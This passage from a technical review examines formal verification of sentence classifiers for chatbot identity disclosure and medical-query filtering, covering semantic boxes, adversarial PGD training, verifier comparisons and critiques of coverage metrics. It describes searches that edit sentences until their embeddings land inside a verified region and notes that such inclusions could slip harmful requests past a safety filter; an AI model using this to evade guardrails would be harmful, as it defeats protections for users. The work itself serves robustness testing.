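| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 0.01 | 88.67% | 97.86% |

Only the smallest cubes verify well, and they rarely contain a new sentence. Even these cubes can't all be verified if the head misclassifies some of the original sentences, because a cube around a misclassified sentence always contains a counterexample.

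### Is it the size or the shape?

Boxes around the rewordings of single sentences are verified more often than cubes with ε = 0.05. On the ordinary medical head, Marabou verified 61.57% of the boxes around Polyjuice edits and 37.96% of the cubes. The boxes also had a larger average volume, 2.01 × 10⁻²⁸ compared with 10⁻³⁰ for the cubes. Casadio and colleagues conclude from results like these that the precision of a region's shape matters as well as its volume.

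This conclusion is plausible, since a box can be narrow in the directions where the head's prediction is likely to change. But the average volumes are weak evidence for it. A single box with sides of 0.15 has a volume of about 1.9 × 10⁻²⁵, which is large enough to produce nearly all of the Polyjuice average even if the other 988 boxes were tiny. The typical Polyjuice box could therefore be smaller than the cubes. A fairer test would pair each box with a cube of the same volume around the same sentence.

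### Adversarial training inside a box

Ordinary training fits the head to individual embeddings, and the head may change its answer between them. Adversarial training searches for these changes and corrects them. Casadio and colleagues adapt projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly moves a vector in the direction that makes the head's error worse. Each step is

*x(t + 1) = proj[x(t) + γ · sign(∇L)].*

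Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss at x(t), γ is the step size, and the sign function keeps only whether each coordinate should go up or down. If a coordinate leaves the box, the projection proj moves it back to the nearest wall. The head then trains on both the original embedding and the vector the attack reaches.

PGD normally uses the same step size in every dimension, which suits a cube because its width is the same in each. A semantic box might be 0.2 wide in one dimension and 0.002 wide in another. With a step size of 0.01, the attack would need 20 steps to cross the first dimension, but a single step would overshoot the second, so it could test only the box's edges in that dimension. The adapted method gives the step size, γ, a separate value for each dimension. If each value were a tenth of the box's width in that dimension, the attack could cross any dimension in ten steps.

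The table compares training methods on the same 989 medical boxes, which enclose Polyjuice edits.

| Training | Test accuracy | Verified by ERAN | Verified by Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.49% | 50.09% | 61.57% |
| Polyjuice edits added to the data | 93.19% | 28.59% | 38.22% |
| Adversarial, in cubes (ε = 0.05) | 95.04% | 59.76% | 66.22% |
| Adversarial, in boxes around typing errors | 95.09% | 55.44% | 76.58% |
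| Adversarial, in boxes around Polyjuice edits | 93.49% | 57.36% | 82.24% |

Data augmentation, which adds the edits to the training data, made the boxes much harder to verify, even though the head had trained on edits of the type they enclose. Augmentation gives the head more points to fit but doesn't constrain how it classifies the vectors between them. Accuracy on the original training sentences rose from 96.32% to 98.19% while test accuracy fell, so the head may have fitted its boundary too closely to individual points. The effect was less consistent on the robot-identity data, where adding typing errors raised Marabou's result on the boxes around typing errors from 4.88% to 8.49%.

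Adversarial training in the boxes raised the percentage Marabou verified by about 21 points and lowered test accuracy by one point. Casadio and colleagues credit the information about paraphrases that the boxes contain, because training in plain cubes helped less. Marabou's results for these boxes support this explanation, at 82.24% after training in the Polyjuice boxes and 66.22% after training in cubes. ERAN's results slightly favor training in cubes, at 59.76% against 57.36%. Marabou can prove more, so its ranking deserves more weight, but a claim about training shouldn't depend on the choice of verifier.

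The training method may explain why ERAN's figures improved so little. When Jia and colleagues trained classifiers against word substitutions, they minimised the upper bound that their verifier computed. PGD training instead uses actual vectors that the attack finds. This can make a head robust throughout a box without making that robustness easy to prove, and a verifier with loose bounds then fails to certify much of the improvement.

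### Four verifiers on one network

A one-input example shows how verifiers can disagree about a robust region. Suppose the margin is

*0.2 + ReLU(x) − 0.5x,*

where x lies between −1 and 1. The smallest margin is 0.2, at x = 0, so the region is robust. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms separately. ReLU(x) is at least 0 and −0.5x is at least −0.5, which gives a lower bound of −0.3, and the proof fails.

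Many verifiers instead put a straight line underneath the ReLU and keep track of x. The line has to stay below the ReLU over the whole range, and the choice of slope matters:

| Line under the ReLU | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 |
| x | −0.3 |
| 0.5x | 0.2 |

Another solution is to split the problem by the sign of x. When x is negative, ReLU(x) is 0 and the margin is 0.2 − 0.5x. When x is positive, ReLU(x) is x and the margin is 0.2 + 0.5x. Neither margin falls below 0.2, so the region passes. Splitting gives exact answers, but the number of cases can double with every ReLU. A head with 128 hidden units has up to 2¹²⁸ cases, although initial bounds usually determine the sign of many units' inputs, so those units don't need to be split.

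Four verifiers combine these ideas differently:

- **ERAN** encloses each ReLU between straight lines and carries the bounds through the network. As Casadio and colleagues use it, it is incomplete.
- **CORA** computes a set that contains every output the network can produce from the region. It is also incomplete, but it accepts zonotopes as input regions.
- **Marabou** turns the network and region into linear constraints and searches through the cases of the ReLUs. It is complete for networks like this one.
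- **Alpha-beta-CROWN** starts with linear bounds, adjusts the lines to tighten them, and splits ReLUs where the answer is still unclear. It can run on graphics processors, which handle many calculations at once.

The table compares all four on the medical head after adversarial training in Polyjuice boxes.

| Verifier | Region | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | Rotated boxes | 88.41% |
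| Marabou | Rotated boxes | 82.24% |
| ERAN | Rotated boxes | 57.36% |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 55.73% |
| CORA | Rotated boxes | 29.10% |

The four rows for rotated boxes use the same network and the same boxes, so the differences between them come from the verifiers. If alpha-beta-CROWN's proofs are correct, at least 88.41% of the boxes are robust, and ERAN failed to verify about a third of those. A study that used only CORA with boxes would have reported 29.10% and made the head look fragile.

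Marabou and alpha-beta-CROWN should agree if both are complete and have unlimited time. The gap of about six points, or 61 boxes, probably comes from time limits, although rounding or a software error could contribute. Casadio and colleagues state elsewhere that Marabou verifies more regions than alpha-beta-CROWN, which contradicts this table. The remaining 11.59% could include boxes with real counterexamples or boxes that the verifier didn't finish. Verifiability counts both as unverified, so it would help to report them separately.

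CORA's two rows show the effect of shape alone. A zonotope can follow correlations between dimensions, so it can enclose the same sentences more tightly than a box, and nearly twice as many zonotopes as boxes passed. Casadio and colleagues suggest that complete verifiers might do even better with zonotopes, but the leading ones don't accept them. However, a tighter region may contain fewer unseen paraphrases, so a higher pass rate alone doesn't make zonotopes the better choice.

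ANTONIO makes these comparisons easier to run. It saves networks in ONNX and queries in VNNLIB, the formats that the annual verification competition requires. For a 30-dimensional box, a query has 60 limits on the inputs and a condition on the two output scores. In 2024, Casadio and colleagues used the tool to contribute the competition's first language benchmark. Alpha-beta-CROWN was the best-performing verifier that year.

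### Why the robot-identity questions are harder

With the best combination of training and rule-based boxes for each dataset, Marabou verified 45.87% of boxes on the robot-identity data and 83.48% on the medical data. The robot-identity result was for boxes around sentences with a repeated letter, and adversarial training in boxes around typing errors had raised it from 9.46%.

Marabou verified 1.79% of the robot-identity cubes with ε = 0.05 and 37.96% of the medical ones. After adversarial training in the cubes, the figures were 18.46% and 62.57%. The size of the cubes can't explain the difference between the datasets, because the cubes have the same width in both and the embeddings are spread over similar ranges. A box around all the training sentences would have the same volume as a cube with sides of 0.72 for the robot-identity data and 0.69 for the medical data.

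A more likely explanation is that the robot-identity classes lie closer together. A question about a sore knee has little in common with most non-medical queries, so a box can enclose the medical questions without reaching the others. Many negative robot-identity sentences were written to resemble the positive ones, such as "are robot you you a", which the dataset labels as negative because it is ungrammatical. The rule that swaps neighbouring words can turn "Are you a robot?" into something very similar that counts as positive. A box around the positive versions may then come close to the negative sentence or contain it.

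Labeling the unclear sentences as positive makes this harder because it extends the positive class into cases where people disagree, which leaves less distance between the classes.

Some of these failures may be desirable, because a head can pass verification on a box that contains a negative sentence only by misclassifying that sentence. A figure of 45.87% could reflect an unreliable head, badly drawn boxes, or both.

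### Harder rewordings and larger encoders

In the later experiments, each box contained up to 16 rewordings: five with typing errors, six with word-level changes and five from Vicuna. The table gives Marabou's results with the 22-million-parameter encoder. The "filtered" boxes leave out rewordings that failed the cosine-similarity check.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training, filtered |
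|---|---|---|---|
| Robot identity | 2.56% | 15.92% | 21.89% |
| Medical | 58.71% | 70.61% | 73.47% |

Vicuna's wrongly classed rewordings probably account for part of the low robot-identity figures. Filtering helped, but it's unclear why. It may have removed rewordings that changed the meaning, but it also removed the embeddings that pointed furthest away from the original, which shrinks the box whatever those sentences meant. The boxes' average volume fell by several orders of magnitude, and smaller boxes are easier to verify.

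Adversarial training also made the robot-identity head classify more sentences as positive. Without filtering, its recall (the share of positive test sentences it identified) rose from 91.29% to 98.63%, while its precision (the share of its positive classifications that were correct) fell from 95.68% to 84.97%. All the boxes belong to the positive class, so enlarging the region that a head classifies as positive can make more of them verifiable. Some of the gain in verifiability therefore came from a boundary shift that misclassifies more negative sentences, though this may be acceptable for a disclosure filter.

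Larger encoders did not help. With an encoder of 2.7 billion parameters, adversarial training raised verifiability from 0.35% to 11.63% on the robot-identity data and from 13.44% to 24.92% on the medical data. The robot-identity head's precision dropped to 60.18%. If the test set is as evenly divided as the full dataset, a head that labelled every sentence positive would have a precision of about 50%, so this head had moved far toward labelling everything positive and still failed verification on most boxes.

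Casadio and colleagues link the lower verifiability to volume, because the boxes from the larger encoders were 52 to 55 orders of magnitude bigger, which in 30 dimensions means sides roughly 54 to 68 times as long. But each encoder has its own scale. If one encoder's outputs were all 60 times as large as another's, its boxes would be about 53 orders of magnitude bigger even though the relative positions of the sentences were the same. Volumes from different encoders are comparable only after adjusting for the spread of the embeddings, and the same applies to any fixed value of ε.

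## How many unseen paraphrases a region covers

Most users will write something that the researchers have never seen, so a set of boxes needs to catch new wordings as well as pass verification. Coverage estimates how many it catches. If V is a set of embedded test sentences, then

*coverage = (the number of vectors in V that lie in at least one region) / (the number of vectors in V).*

Casadio and colleagues introduced this measure as "generalisability". They assume that every test sentence has the same class as its original. If a sentence doesn't, the measure can count its wrongful inclusion in the region as a success.

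A rewording counts as covered even if it falls in the box around a different original. For example, a version of "Are you a robot?" can fall in the box around "Am I speaking with a person?", which is harmless because both boxes have the same class. The formula also leaves out the classifier head, so it counts unverified boxes.

### Small regions pass and large regions cover

Casadio and colleagues made a test set by applying their character and word rules repeatedly, at random places, to the positive training sentences. This gave 144,500 altered robot-identity questions. The medical test set has 11,209 sentences and also includes Polyjuice edits. The table compares coverage with the share of regions that each verifier proved for the head with ordinary training. A dash means the study gives no figure.

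| Data | Region | Verified by ERAN | Verified by Marabou | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot identity | Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | – | 1.95% |
| Robot identity | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Robot identity | Boxes around word edits | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| Robot identity | One shrunken box | 0% | – | 50.91% |
| Medical | Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 97.86% | – | 0.09% |
| Medical | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
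| Medical | Boxes around Polyjuice edits | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |
| Medical | One shrunken box | 0% | – | 37.13% |

The smallest medical cubes, 989 in all, together contain 10 of the 11,209 test sentences. The smallest robot-identity cubes contain 2,821 sentences, or about one per cube. Some of these may be exact copies of the originals because the tense rule, for example, leaves a sentence unchanged if it has no present-tense verb.

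Making the cubes ten times as wide raises coverage to 38.47% on the robot-identity data, but ERAN can't verify any of them. The study's text reports coverage of "up to 48%" for these cubes, which doesn't match its tables. The word boxes have higher coverage and verification rates than the wide cubes. On the medical data, the Polyjuice boxes are much easier to verify than the wide cubes but cover only 28 more sentences, even though the boxes' average volume is about 200 times as large.

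Casadio and colleagues find the 47.67% encouraging because the word boxes together occupy only about 6 × 10⁻²³ of the volume of a box around all the training sentences. But altered sentences aren't spread randomly through that space. A typing error usually leaves a sentence's embedding close to where it was, so even a small region around the original can contain many altered sentences. The wide cubes are a better baseline, because they have a similar volume and use no information about rewordings. The word boxes' coverage is about nine percentage points higher than that of the cubes.

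*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) reports a related trade-off for regions drawn around the representations of harmful prompts inside guardrail classifiers. For a BERT-based guardrail, a finer set of regions kept precision near 100% but had lower recall (the share of harmful prompts inside the regions) than a single large box.

### Why a box misses new rewordings

In 30 dimensions, a new sentence is unlikely to fall inside a word box. Each box encloses the embeddings of seven sentences, the original and six edits. Suppose an eighth sentence comes from the same source as the other seven. In any one dimension, its coordinate is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest among the eight. It falls outside the box's range if it is the lowest or the highest, so it falls inside with probability 6/8, or 75%.

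To be covered, the sentence has to stay inside in every dimension. If the dimensions were independent, the chance would be 0.75³⁰, or about 0.02%. If they always moved together, it would be 75%. For a box around n embeddings and d independent directions, the chance is

*((n − 1)/(n + 1))ᵈ.*

| Embeddings in the box | 5 independent directions | 30 independent directions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24% | 0.02% |
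| 17 | 55% | 3% |
| 87 | 89% | 50% |
| 1,170 | 99% | 95% |

The reported 47.67% is far above 0.02%. This may be because the edits vary in only a few directions, because neighbouring boxes contain sentences that fall outside their own, or because some test sentences duplicate the ones used to build the boxes.

The number of directions probably depends on how much of the sentence changes. *Controlled Paraphrase Geometry in Sentence Embedding Space* (2026) examines sentences made from templates with several slots. When more slots vary together, the embeddings spread through a region with more dimensions. Single edits should therefore be easier to cover than full rewordings, which change many parts of a sentence at once. Combined edits can also move an embedding further than separate ones. If one edit moves a coordinate by 0.03 and another moves it by 0.04, both together might move it by about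 0.07, outside a box that ends at 0.04.

### Coverage by proved regions

The 47.67% includes sentences in boxes that failed verification, and those sentences have no guarantee. Adversarial training raised the share of word boxes that Marabou could verify from 11.69% to 45.12%. The training changed the head but not the boxes, so coverage stayed the same.

As an illustration, suppose the covered sentences were spread evenly across the boxes and no boxes overlapped. The proved boxes would then cover

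*0.4512 × 47.67% ≈ 21.5%*

of the test set. With the ordinary head, the same calculation gives 5.6%. The true figures could be lower, because large boxes tend to catch more sentences and are harder to prove. They could also be higher, because a sentence in several overlapping boxes needs only one of them to pass.

In their later experiments, where the boxes also enclose Vicuna's rewordings, Casadio and colleagues count only verified boxes toward coverage. The table shows this coverage alongside Marabou's verification rates for the smallest encoder.

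| Data | Training | Boxes verified | Test sentences in a verified box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot identity | Ordinary | 2.56% | 2.85% |
| Robot identity | Adversarial | 15.92% | 19.00% |
| Robot identity | Adversarial, filtered | 21.89% | 21.65% |
| Medical | Ordinary | 58.71% | 58.82% |
| Medical | Adversarial | 70.61% | 70.05% |
| Medical | Adversarial, filtered | 73.47% | 70.60% |

The test sentences are probably the same ones used to build the boxes, so the strong medical results may not show how many unseen paraphrases the boxes cover. The robot-identity test set has 44,013 sentences, exactly as many as Casadio and colleagues generated to build the boxes (14,450 character edits, 17,340 word edits and 12,223 Vicuna rewordings). The medical counts match too, at 15,530. Vicuna didn't return five usable rewordings for every sentence, so a second run would be unlikely to produce exactly the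 same totals.

If the two sets are the same, every test sentence lies in its own unfiltered box by construction. All the boxes together would cover 100% of the test set, and the verified boxes would cover roughly the share of boxes that passed. The last two columns of the table are close, which is consistent with this. Coverage is somewhat higher on the robot-identity data, probably because many of those questions are near copies of one another and their boxes overlap. If the sets are the same, the 70.60% would mostly repeat the verification rate and would be very weak evidence about wordings that nobody had generated before.

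Casadio and colleagues found that filtering out rewordings with low cosine similarity made the boxes smaller but increased coverage, which they call somewhat unexpected. They suggest that the boxes became more precise. A simpler explanation is that more boxes passed verification and so counted toward coverage. The ratio of coverage to verifiability fell after filtering, from 1.19 to 0.99 on the robot-identity data.

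A classifier can label a sentence correctly even when the sentence lies outside every verified box. After adversarial training without filtering, the robot-identity head recognised 94.66% of the positive sentences in an altered version of the held-out test data, while its verified boxes contained 19.00% of the generated rewordings. The two figures come from different sets of sentences, but the difference is large enough to suggest that most of the head's correct answers are unverified.

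Casadio and colleagues argue that 21.65% coverage is still enough for a robust filter, because the robot-identity data contain many wordings of the same question. That variety makes the test harder, but the remaining 78% of rewordings still have no guarantee. If a law requires a system to disclose that it is a robot whenever a user sincerely asks, disclosure in most of these cases depends on the classifier head's ordinary accuracy.

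### Test sentences made by the same rules

The earlier test set of 144,500 sentences has a milder version of the same problem. The word boxes contain one edit from each of six word rules, and the test set reuses those six rules and adds five character rules. Three of the word rules change only verbs, so in a sentence with one verb, each is likely to produce the same edit every time. If all eleven rules supplied equal numbers of test sentences, these three would supply 27%. Unless someone removed the duplicates, up to 27 of the 47.67 points could come from sentences that the boxes were certain to contain.

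The cubes have no such benefit, because they are drawn without any rewordings. Some of the word boxes' nine-point advantage over the cubes may therefore come from the choice of test set. The advantage is only a quarter of a point on the medical data, where most of the listed test rules differ from the Polyjuice edits inside the boxes. This is consistent with that explanation, but the two datasets differ in other ways, and it's unclear exactly what the medical test set contains. Twelve types of edit applied four times each would give 48 sentences per original, but the published total is about 11. The list also includes negation and changes of tense, which Casadio and colleagues otherwise leave out for medical queries.

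The robot-identity test set also leaves out full rewordings and has only character and word edits. It can contain "Can u tell me if you were a chatbot?" but not "Am I talking to a machine?" Full rewordings tend to lie further from the original. With the smallest encoder, the cosine-similarity filter kept only 67% of Vicuna's rewordings of positive robot-identity questions, but 88% of the character edits and 99% of the word edits. The test therefore probably overstates how many natural paraphrases the boxes would contain.

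All of these coverage tests also start from sentences that already have a box, so they don't measure what happens when a user asks about a medical complaint missing from the training data. Casadio and colleagues acknowledge that some unseen medical queries will fall outside the verified regions. A query about a new complaint isn't a paraphrase of anything in the data, so it needs a separate test, but a deployed filter would still have to handle it.

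### Testing with an unseen generator

A better test would build the boxes from one generator's output and measure coverage on another's. For example, boxes built from character and word edits could be tested on Vicuna's rewordings, back-translations and questions written by people. Their coverage could then be compared with coverage of new output from the original generator, with duplicates removed.

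If coverage were 45% on the fresh output and 40% on the new generator's paraphrases, the boxes would have captured something about the question that doesn't depend on how the rewordings were made. If coverage fell to 4%, they would mostly have captured patterns specific to one generator. A fall that large is plausible in 30 dimensions. If a rewording has a 97.5% chance of staying inside the box in each of 30 independent dimensions, coverage is about 47%, but if the chance is 90% per dimension, coverage is about 4%.

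People would need to check the class of the test sentences, and the researcher should report coverage by all boxes separately from coverage by proved boxes. Fifty rewordings of one question provide less information than rewordings of fifty questions, so the margin of error should depend mainly on the number of original questions.

Casadio and colleagues don't report this type of test for their semantic boxes. Both of their test sets include rewordings from the generators used to draw the boxes, and they don't break coverage down by generator. It is therefore unknown how much of the 47.67% would remain with a different generator.

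Generating more rewordings with the same tool may not solve the problem. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives conditions under which random samples are likely to cover a whole region of paraphrases, in the sense that every point has a sample within distance δ. Suppose M small balls of radius δ/2 are enough to cover the region, and each sample has at least a probability p of landing in any given ball. With K independent samples,

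*the probability of covering the region ≥ 1 − M(1 − p)ᴷ.*

With M = 1,000 and p = 1%, about 1,000 samples give a 95% chance of success. The number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of dimensions, d, because p is proportional to δ^d. In ten dimensions, halving δ makes p about a thousand times smaller.

The result also requires the sampler to have some chance of reaching every part of the region, so it explicitly excludes samplers that produce discrete paraphrases. Vicuna is one of these, since it outputs sentences rather than arbitrary vectors. It may tend to phrase questions in certain ways and almost never produce the blunt or ungrammatical versions that users type. Thousands of further samples could then land in the same part of the embedding space and leave other parts of the region unsampled.

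## Finding sentences that falsify a verified region

A coverage test assumes that every test sentence has the right class, so it can't show whether a verified region also contains sentences that don't belong there. Finding those sentences requires a separate search, which can also look for paraphrases outside the region that the classifier gets wrong.

### The search in both directions

Suppose a verifier has proved that the head N assigns class c to every vector in a box S. The basic search has five steps:

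1. Generate candidate sentences with any of the methods described earlier.
2. Embed each candidate with the same encoder, PCA and rotation that produced the box.
3. Check whether every coordinate lies between the box's limits.
4. If the candidate is outside the box, run N on it.
5. Have a person or a checker decide whether the sentence belongs to class c, without seeing the results of steps 3 and 4.

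A candidate inside the box is a false inclusion if it doesn't belong to class c. A candidate outside the box that does belong to c is a missed paraphrase, which causes harm only if N also misclassifies it. Running N on the candidates inside the box also tests the verifier and takes little compute, since N should assign all of them to c.

Embedding a sentence takes milliseconds, but a person has to judge it. To find errors, people only need to label the candidates inside the box and the outside candidates that N rejects. If 40 of 10,000 candidates are inside and N rejects 300 of the rest, people need to read 340 sentences.

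A false inclusion is most likely to be a small edit that changes the class, such as "Can u tell me if Alexa is a chatbot?" A missed paraphrase is more likely to be a complete rewording, such as "Am I talking to a machine?"

Candidates don't have to be random. If the box runs from lⱼ to uⱼ in dimension j, the squared distance from a vector x to the box is

*d² = the sum over j of max(lⱼ − xⱼ, 0, xⱼ − uⱼ)².*

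A program can start with a sentence of the wrong class and replace one word at a time, keeping each change that moves the sentence's embedding closer to the verified region. It repeats this until the distance reaches zero, which means the embedding is inside the region. A person then checks that the sentence's class is still wrong. Synonym attacks search similarly, but they use the classifier's score instead of the distance to a region to choose which changes to keep.

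### Embedding error

Casadio and colleagues carried out a simple version of the search for false inclusions, without the guidance. They summarise its result in a metric called embedding error. For regions S₁, …, S_l that should contain only one class, and a set V of embedded sentences from other classes,

*embedding error = (the number of regions that contain at least one vector in V) / l.*

They also report the share of V that lies in at least one region, which they call "false positives". The embedding error counts a region with one wrong sentence the same as a region with fifty, but the false positive share does not.

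In an earlier version of the paper, Casadio and colleagues called the same metric "falsifiability" and reported the same numbers. They wrote that a wrongly included sentence "falsifies the verification guarantee". The new name is probably clearer, because the proof about N still holds and only the claim about meaning fails. But it seems to suggest that the encoder is at fault, and the paper also lists faulty rewordings as a cause.

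The candidates were negative sentences reworded in the same ways as the positive ones. There were 40,270 candidates for the robot-identity data and 12,709 for the medical data. Each candidate kept the class of its original sentence, and nobody judged them individually.

Vicuna would have been a poor substitute for a human judge. When Casadio and colleagues prompted it to recognise questions about its identity, its precision was 51.67% and its recall was 58.35%, and they had to leave out about 40% of its answers because interface errors had returned them empty. On medical queries, its precision was 58.95% and its recall was 70.22%.

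The study compared all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (22 million parameters) with two GPT-based encoders (1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters). The table gives the results for the robot-identity data, with Marabou as the verifier.

| Encoder | Training | Boxes verified | Verified boxes with a false inclusion | Negative rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22M | Ordinary | 2.56% | 1 | 27 |
| 22M | Adversarial | 15.92% | 1 | 72 |
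| 22M | Adversarial, filtered | 21.89% | 3 | 101 |
| 1.3B | Ordinary | 0.34% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.3B | Adversarial, filtered | 11.27% | 2 | 27 |
| 2.7B | Ordinary | 0.35% | 0 | 0 |
| 2.7B | Adversarial, filtered | 11.63% | 1 | 18 |

None of the seven medical combinations had a false inclusion, so the highest embedding error was 3 boxes out of 3,400, or 0.09%. Casadio and colleagues conclude that the problem exists but is less severe than one might fear, and that a researcher could in theory remove the few affected boxes.

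Removing a box withdraws a misleading certificate without changing the classifier N. N would still misclassify every sentence that falsified the box, and the valid paraphrases in the box would lose their certification.

The 0.09% also understates how often a certificate is wrong, because its denominator includes boxes that never received one. The count of affected boxes must include only verified boxes, because it differs between heads tested on the same filtered boxes. With the 1.3-billion-parameter encoder, for example, it was 0 for one head and 2 for the other. If 21.89% of 3,400 boxes passed, about 744 received certificates, and three affected boxes are 0.4% of those. The two zeros for ordinary heads are based on only about 12 certificates each.

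The false inclusions were also concentrated. After adversarial training without filtering, a single verified box contained all 72 negative rewordings. Each sentence has at most 16 rewordings, so these came from at least five negative sentences. A box that large probably doesn't correspond to one meaning.

### The sentences that got in

For the combination with three affected boxes, Casadio and colleagues list three of the negative sentences and their rewordings. Two of them are "Are you a chump?", which became "You a chump", and "Are you a liar", which became "You a liar". Both original questions differ from "Are you a robot?" only in the last word. The box around that question may well contain "You a robot", since deleting a word is one of the rules. The encoder apparently placed the insults nearby.

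These are real false inclusions, but they aren't dangerous, since a user who insults the chatbot would be told that it's a machine. False inclusions would be more dangerous if the boxes certified a safe class. A filter certified to classify everything in a box as harmless would let through any harmful request whose embedding fell inside that box.

The third example, the question about whether having feelings would make a computer "a machine or a person", appears here as a rewording of a negative sentence. In the annotation study, however, the annotators considered whether a *positive* label still applied to the same rewording. If the original sentence is positive, its rewording was used to draw one of the boxes, so the generator caused the false inclusion, not the encoder.

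Some other negative labels are doubtful. Casadio and colleagues ask whether "what is your favorite food" should require the system to disclose that it is an AI, since only a person has a favorite food. If a word swap turned the scrambled negative "are robot you you a" into a proper identity question, the search would wrongly count that question as a false inclusion in the verified region.

### False inclusions that this search would miss

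Casadio and colleagues say that embedding error tests two assumptions: that the encoder keeps different meanings apart, and that the rewordings used to draw the boxes keep their class. But the larger omission is that V contains only rewordings of negative sentences, so a faulty rewording of a positive sentence is never a candidate, even though it lies inside its own unfiltered box by construction.

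The search may have missed many false inclusions. If the error rates that annotators found held for all of Vicuna's rewordings of positive robot-identity questions, between 2,400 and 2,900 of the rewordings would be wrong. If the verified boxes contained a proportional share of these, the search after adversarial training would have missed about 390 false inclusions while finding 72.

The true number could well be smaller, because a box fails verification if it contains a negative sentence that N classifies correctly. This is useful, but it means that a low embedding error among verified boxes doesn't show that the method keeps negative sentences out of its boxes. Testing that would require applying the metric to every box, including those that failed verification.

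With the smallest encoder and filtering, two people could settle the question for the verified boxes by labeling only the roughly 1,800 Vicuna rewordings behind them.

The medical result of zero also comes from a search that was unlikely to find anything. Only 1,137 of the 12,709 candidates were full rewordings by Vicuna. All the candidates started from non-medical queries, most of which are presumably about unrelated subjects. A stronger search would start from a medical query and make the smallest change that made it non-medical, for example by asking about a headache in a song lyric.

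Even so, a much smaller share of the sentences in the verified boxes were negative than among the head's ordinary positive predictions. After adversarial training without filtering, the boxes held 8,361 rewordings of positive questions and 72 of negative ones, so 99.1% were positive if the inherited labels are correct. On altered sentences from the held-out test set, only 81.25% of the head's positive predictions were correct. The comparison favours the boxes because they were drawn around those positive rewordings, but most of the head's false positives do seem to fall outside them.

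### What cosine filtering did

The cosine-similarity filter should reduce false inclusions because it shrinks the boxes. In the robot-identity data, a cube with the boxes' average volume had a side of 0.24 before filtering and 0.15 after.

Yet the number of verified boxes with a false inclusion rose from one to three, and the number of negative rewordings inside them from 72 to 101. Smaller boxes can't explain the increase because, if the axes stay the same, a box drawn around a subset of the rewordings lies entirely within the original box and can't contain any new sentences.

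Embedding error probably rose after filtering because more boxes passed verification. The affected boxes may have contained the same negative sentences before filtering but failed verification for another reason, so the metric didn't count them. The researchers also trained a new head on the filtered boxes, and it may have misclassified sentences that the first head got right. In either case, embedding error can increase while the boxes improve, and a method that verifies no boxes gets the best possible score, zero.

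### Paraphrases that are missed and misclassified

Casadio and colleagues don't turn the reverse search into a metric, but their recall figures provide most of the data needed for one. N provably accepts everything inside a verified box, so any positive sentence that N rejects must be outside every verified box.

The ordinary head had a recall of 71.86% on altered sentences from the robot-identity test set, so it rejected about 28% of the positive ones. Adversarial training reduced this rejection rate to 5.3%, or 5.9% with filtering. A person would still need to read the rejected sentences, because some may no longer be questions about identity.

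If most of them do, these failures matter more than the insults. Casadio and colleagues correctly point out that verification eliminates false negatives within the verified regions, but a user can't tell whether a question falls inside one. At a 5.3% rejection rate, about one altered question in 19 would get no disclosure, whereas only 0.18% of the negative rewordings fell in a verified box.

### When the two aims conflict

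Enlarging a region to catch missed paraphrases may bring in sentences of another class. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, gives a simple way to tell when this is unavoidable for a ball centred on the sentence. For a sentence x with embedding E(x), the preprint defines two radii:

- R_inv is the distance from E(x) to the *farthest* paraphrase on a list of meaning-preserving edits.
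- R_sig is the distance from E(x) to the *nearest* sentence on a list of meaning-changing edits.

The selective gap is the difference between their squares:

*Δ² = R_sig² − R_inv².*

If the gap is positive, a ball with a radius between R_inv and R_sig contains every listed paraphrase and no listed meaning change. Suppose instead that the farthest paraphrase is 0.6 from x and the nearest meaning change is 0.4 from x. The gap is then 0.16 − 0.36 = −0.20. Any ball centred on x that contains the farthest paraphrase also contains the nearest meaning change, so no such ball can separate the two lists.

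A region with a different shape can sometimes include a paraphrase and exclude a closer sentence that changes the meaning. For example, if the original sentence is at (0, 0), the paraphrase at (0.6, 0) and the meaning change at (0, 0.4), a box 0.6 wide and 0.1 high can contain the first two and exclude the third. But if the meaning change is at (0.4, 0), it lies on the straight line between the original and the paraphrase. Balls, boxes and zonotopes are all convex, so they contain the whole line segment between any two of their points. Any such region that contains the original and the paraphrase therefore also contains the meaning change, and the researcher would need several separate regions or another encoder.

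The gap can shrink but not grow as a search continues, because new paraphrases can't reduce R_inv and new meaning changes can't increase R_sig. A negative gap is therefore final if the labels are right, but a positive gap holds only for the sentences tried so far.

Koomullil measured the gap for 209 short questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. GPT-5 wrote 25 paraphrases and 15 meaning-changing edits of each question, and three other language models checked them. The gap was positive for only 29.7% of the questions with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 19.6% with an open encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2. For most questions, at least one paraphrase was farther from the original than at least one meaning-changing edit.

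The result depended on the type of edit. The table gives figures for text-embedding-3-large. A surface change affects only spacing, capitals or punctuation, and an attribute is a detail such as a date or number.

| Meaning-preserving edits | Meaning-changing edits | Questions with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| Surface changes | Different entity | 96.7% |
| Surface changes | Negation | 86.5% |
| Full paraphrases | Different entity | 84.7% |
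| Full paraphrases | Changed attribute | 45.0% |
| All types | All types | 29.7% |

Shorter lists can't produce a smaller gap, so every row for a single pair of types had to be at least as high as the last row. The differences between the pairs are more informative. Koomullil suggests that encoders represent short questions mainly by their surface form, so a full paraphrase moves the embedding further than changing one or two words. The preprint presents this exploratory breakdown as a source of hypotheses.

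Labelling errors could account for some of the negative gaps. With 40 candidates per question, if each label had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 33% of questions would have at least one wrong label. The gap depends entirely on the farthest paraphrase and the nearest change, so an error matters only if one of those two sentences is mislabelled.

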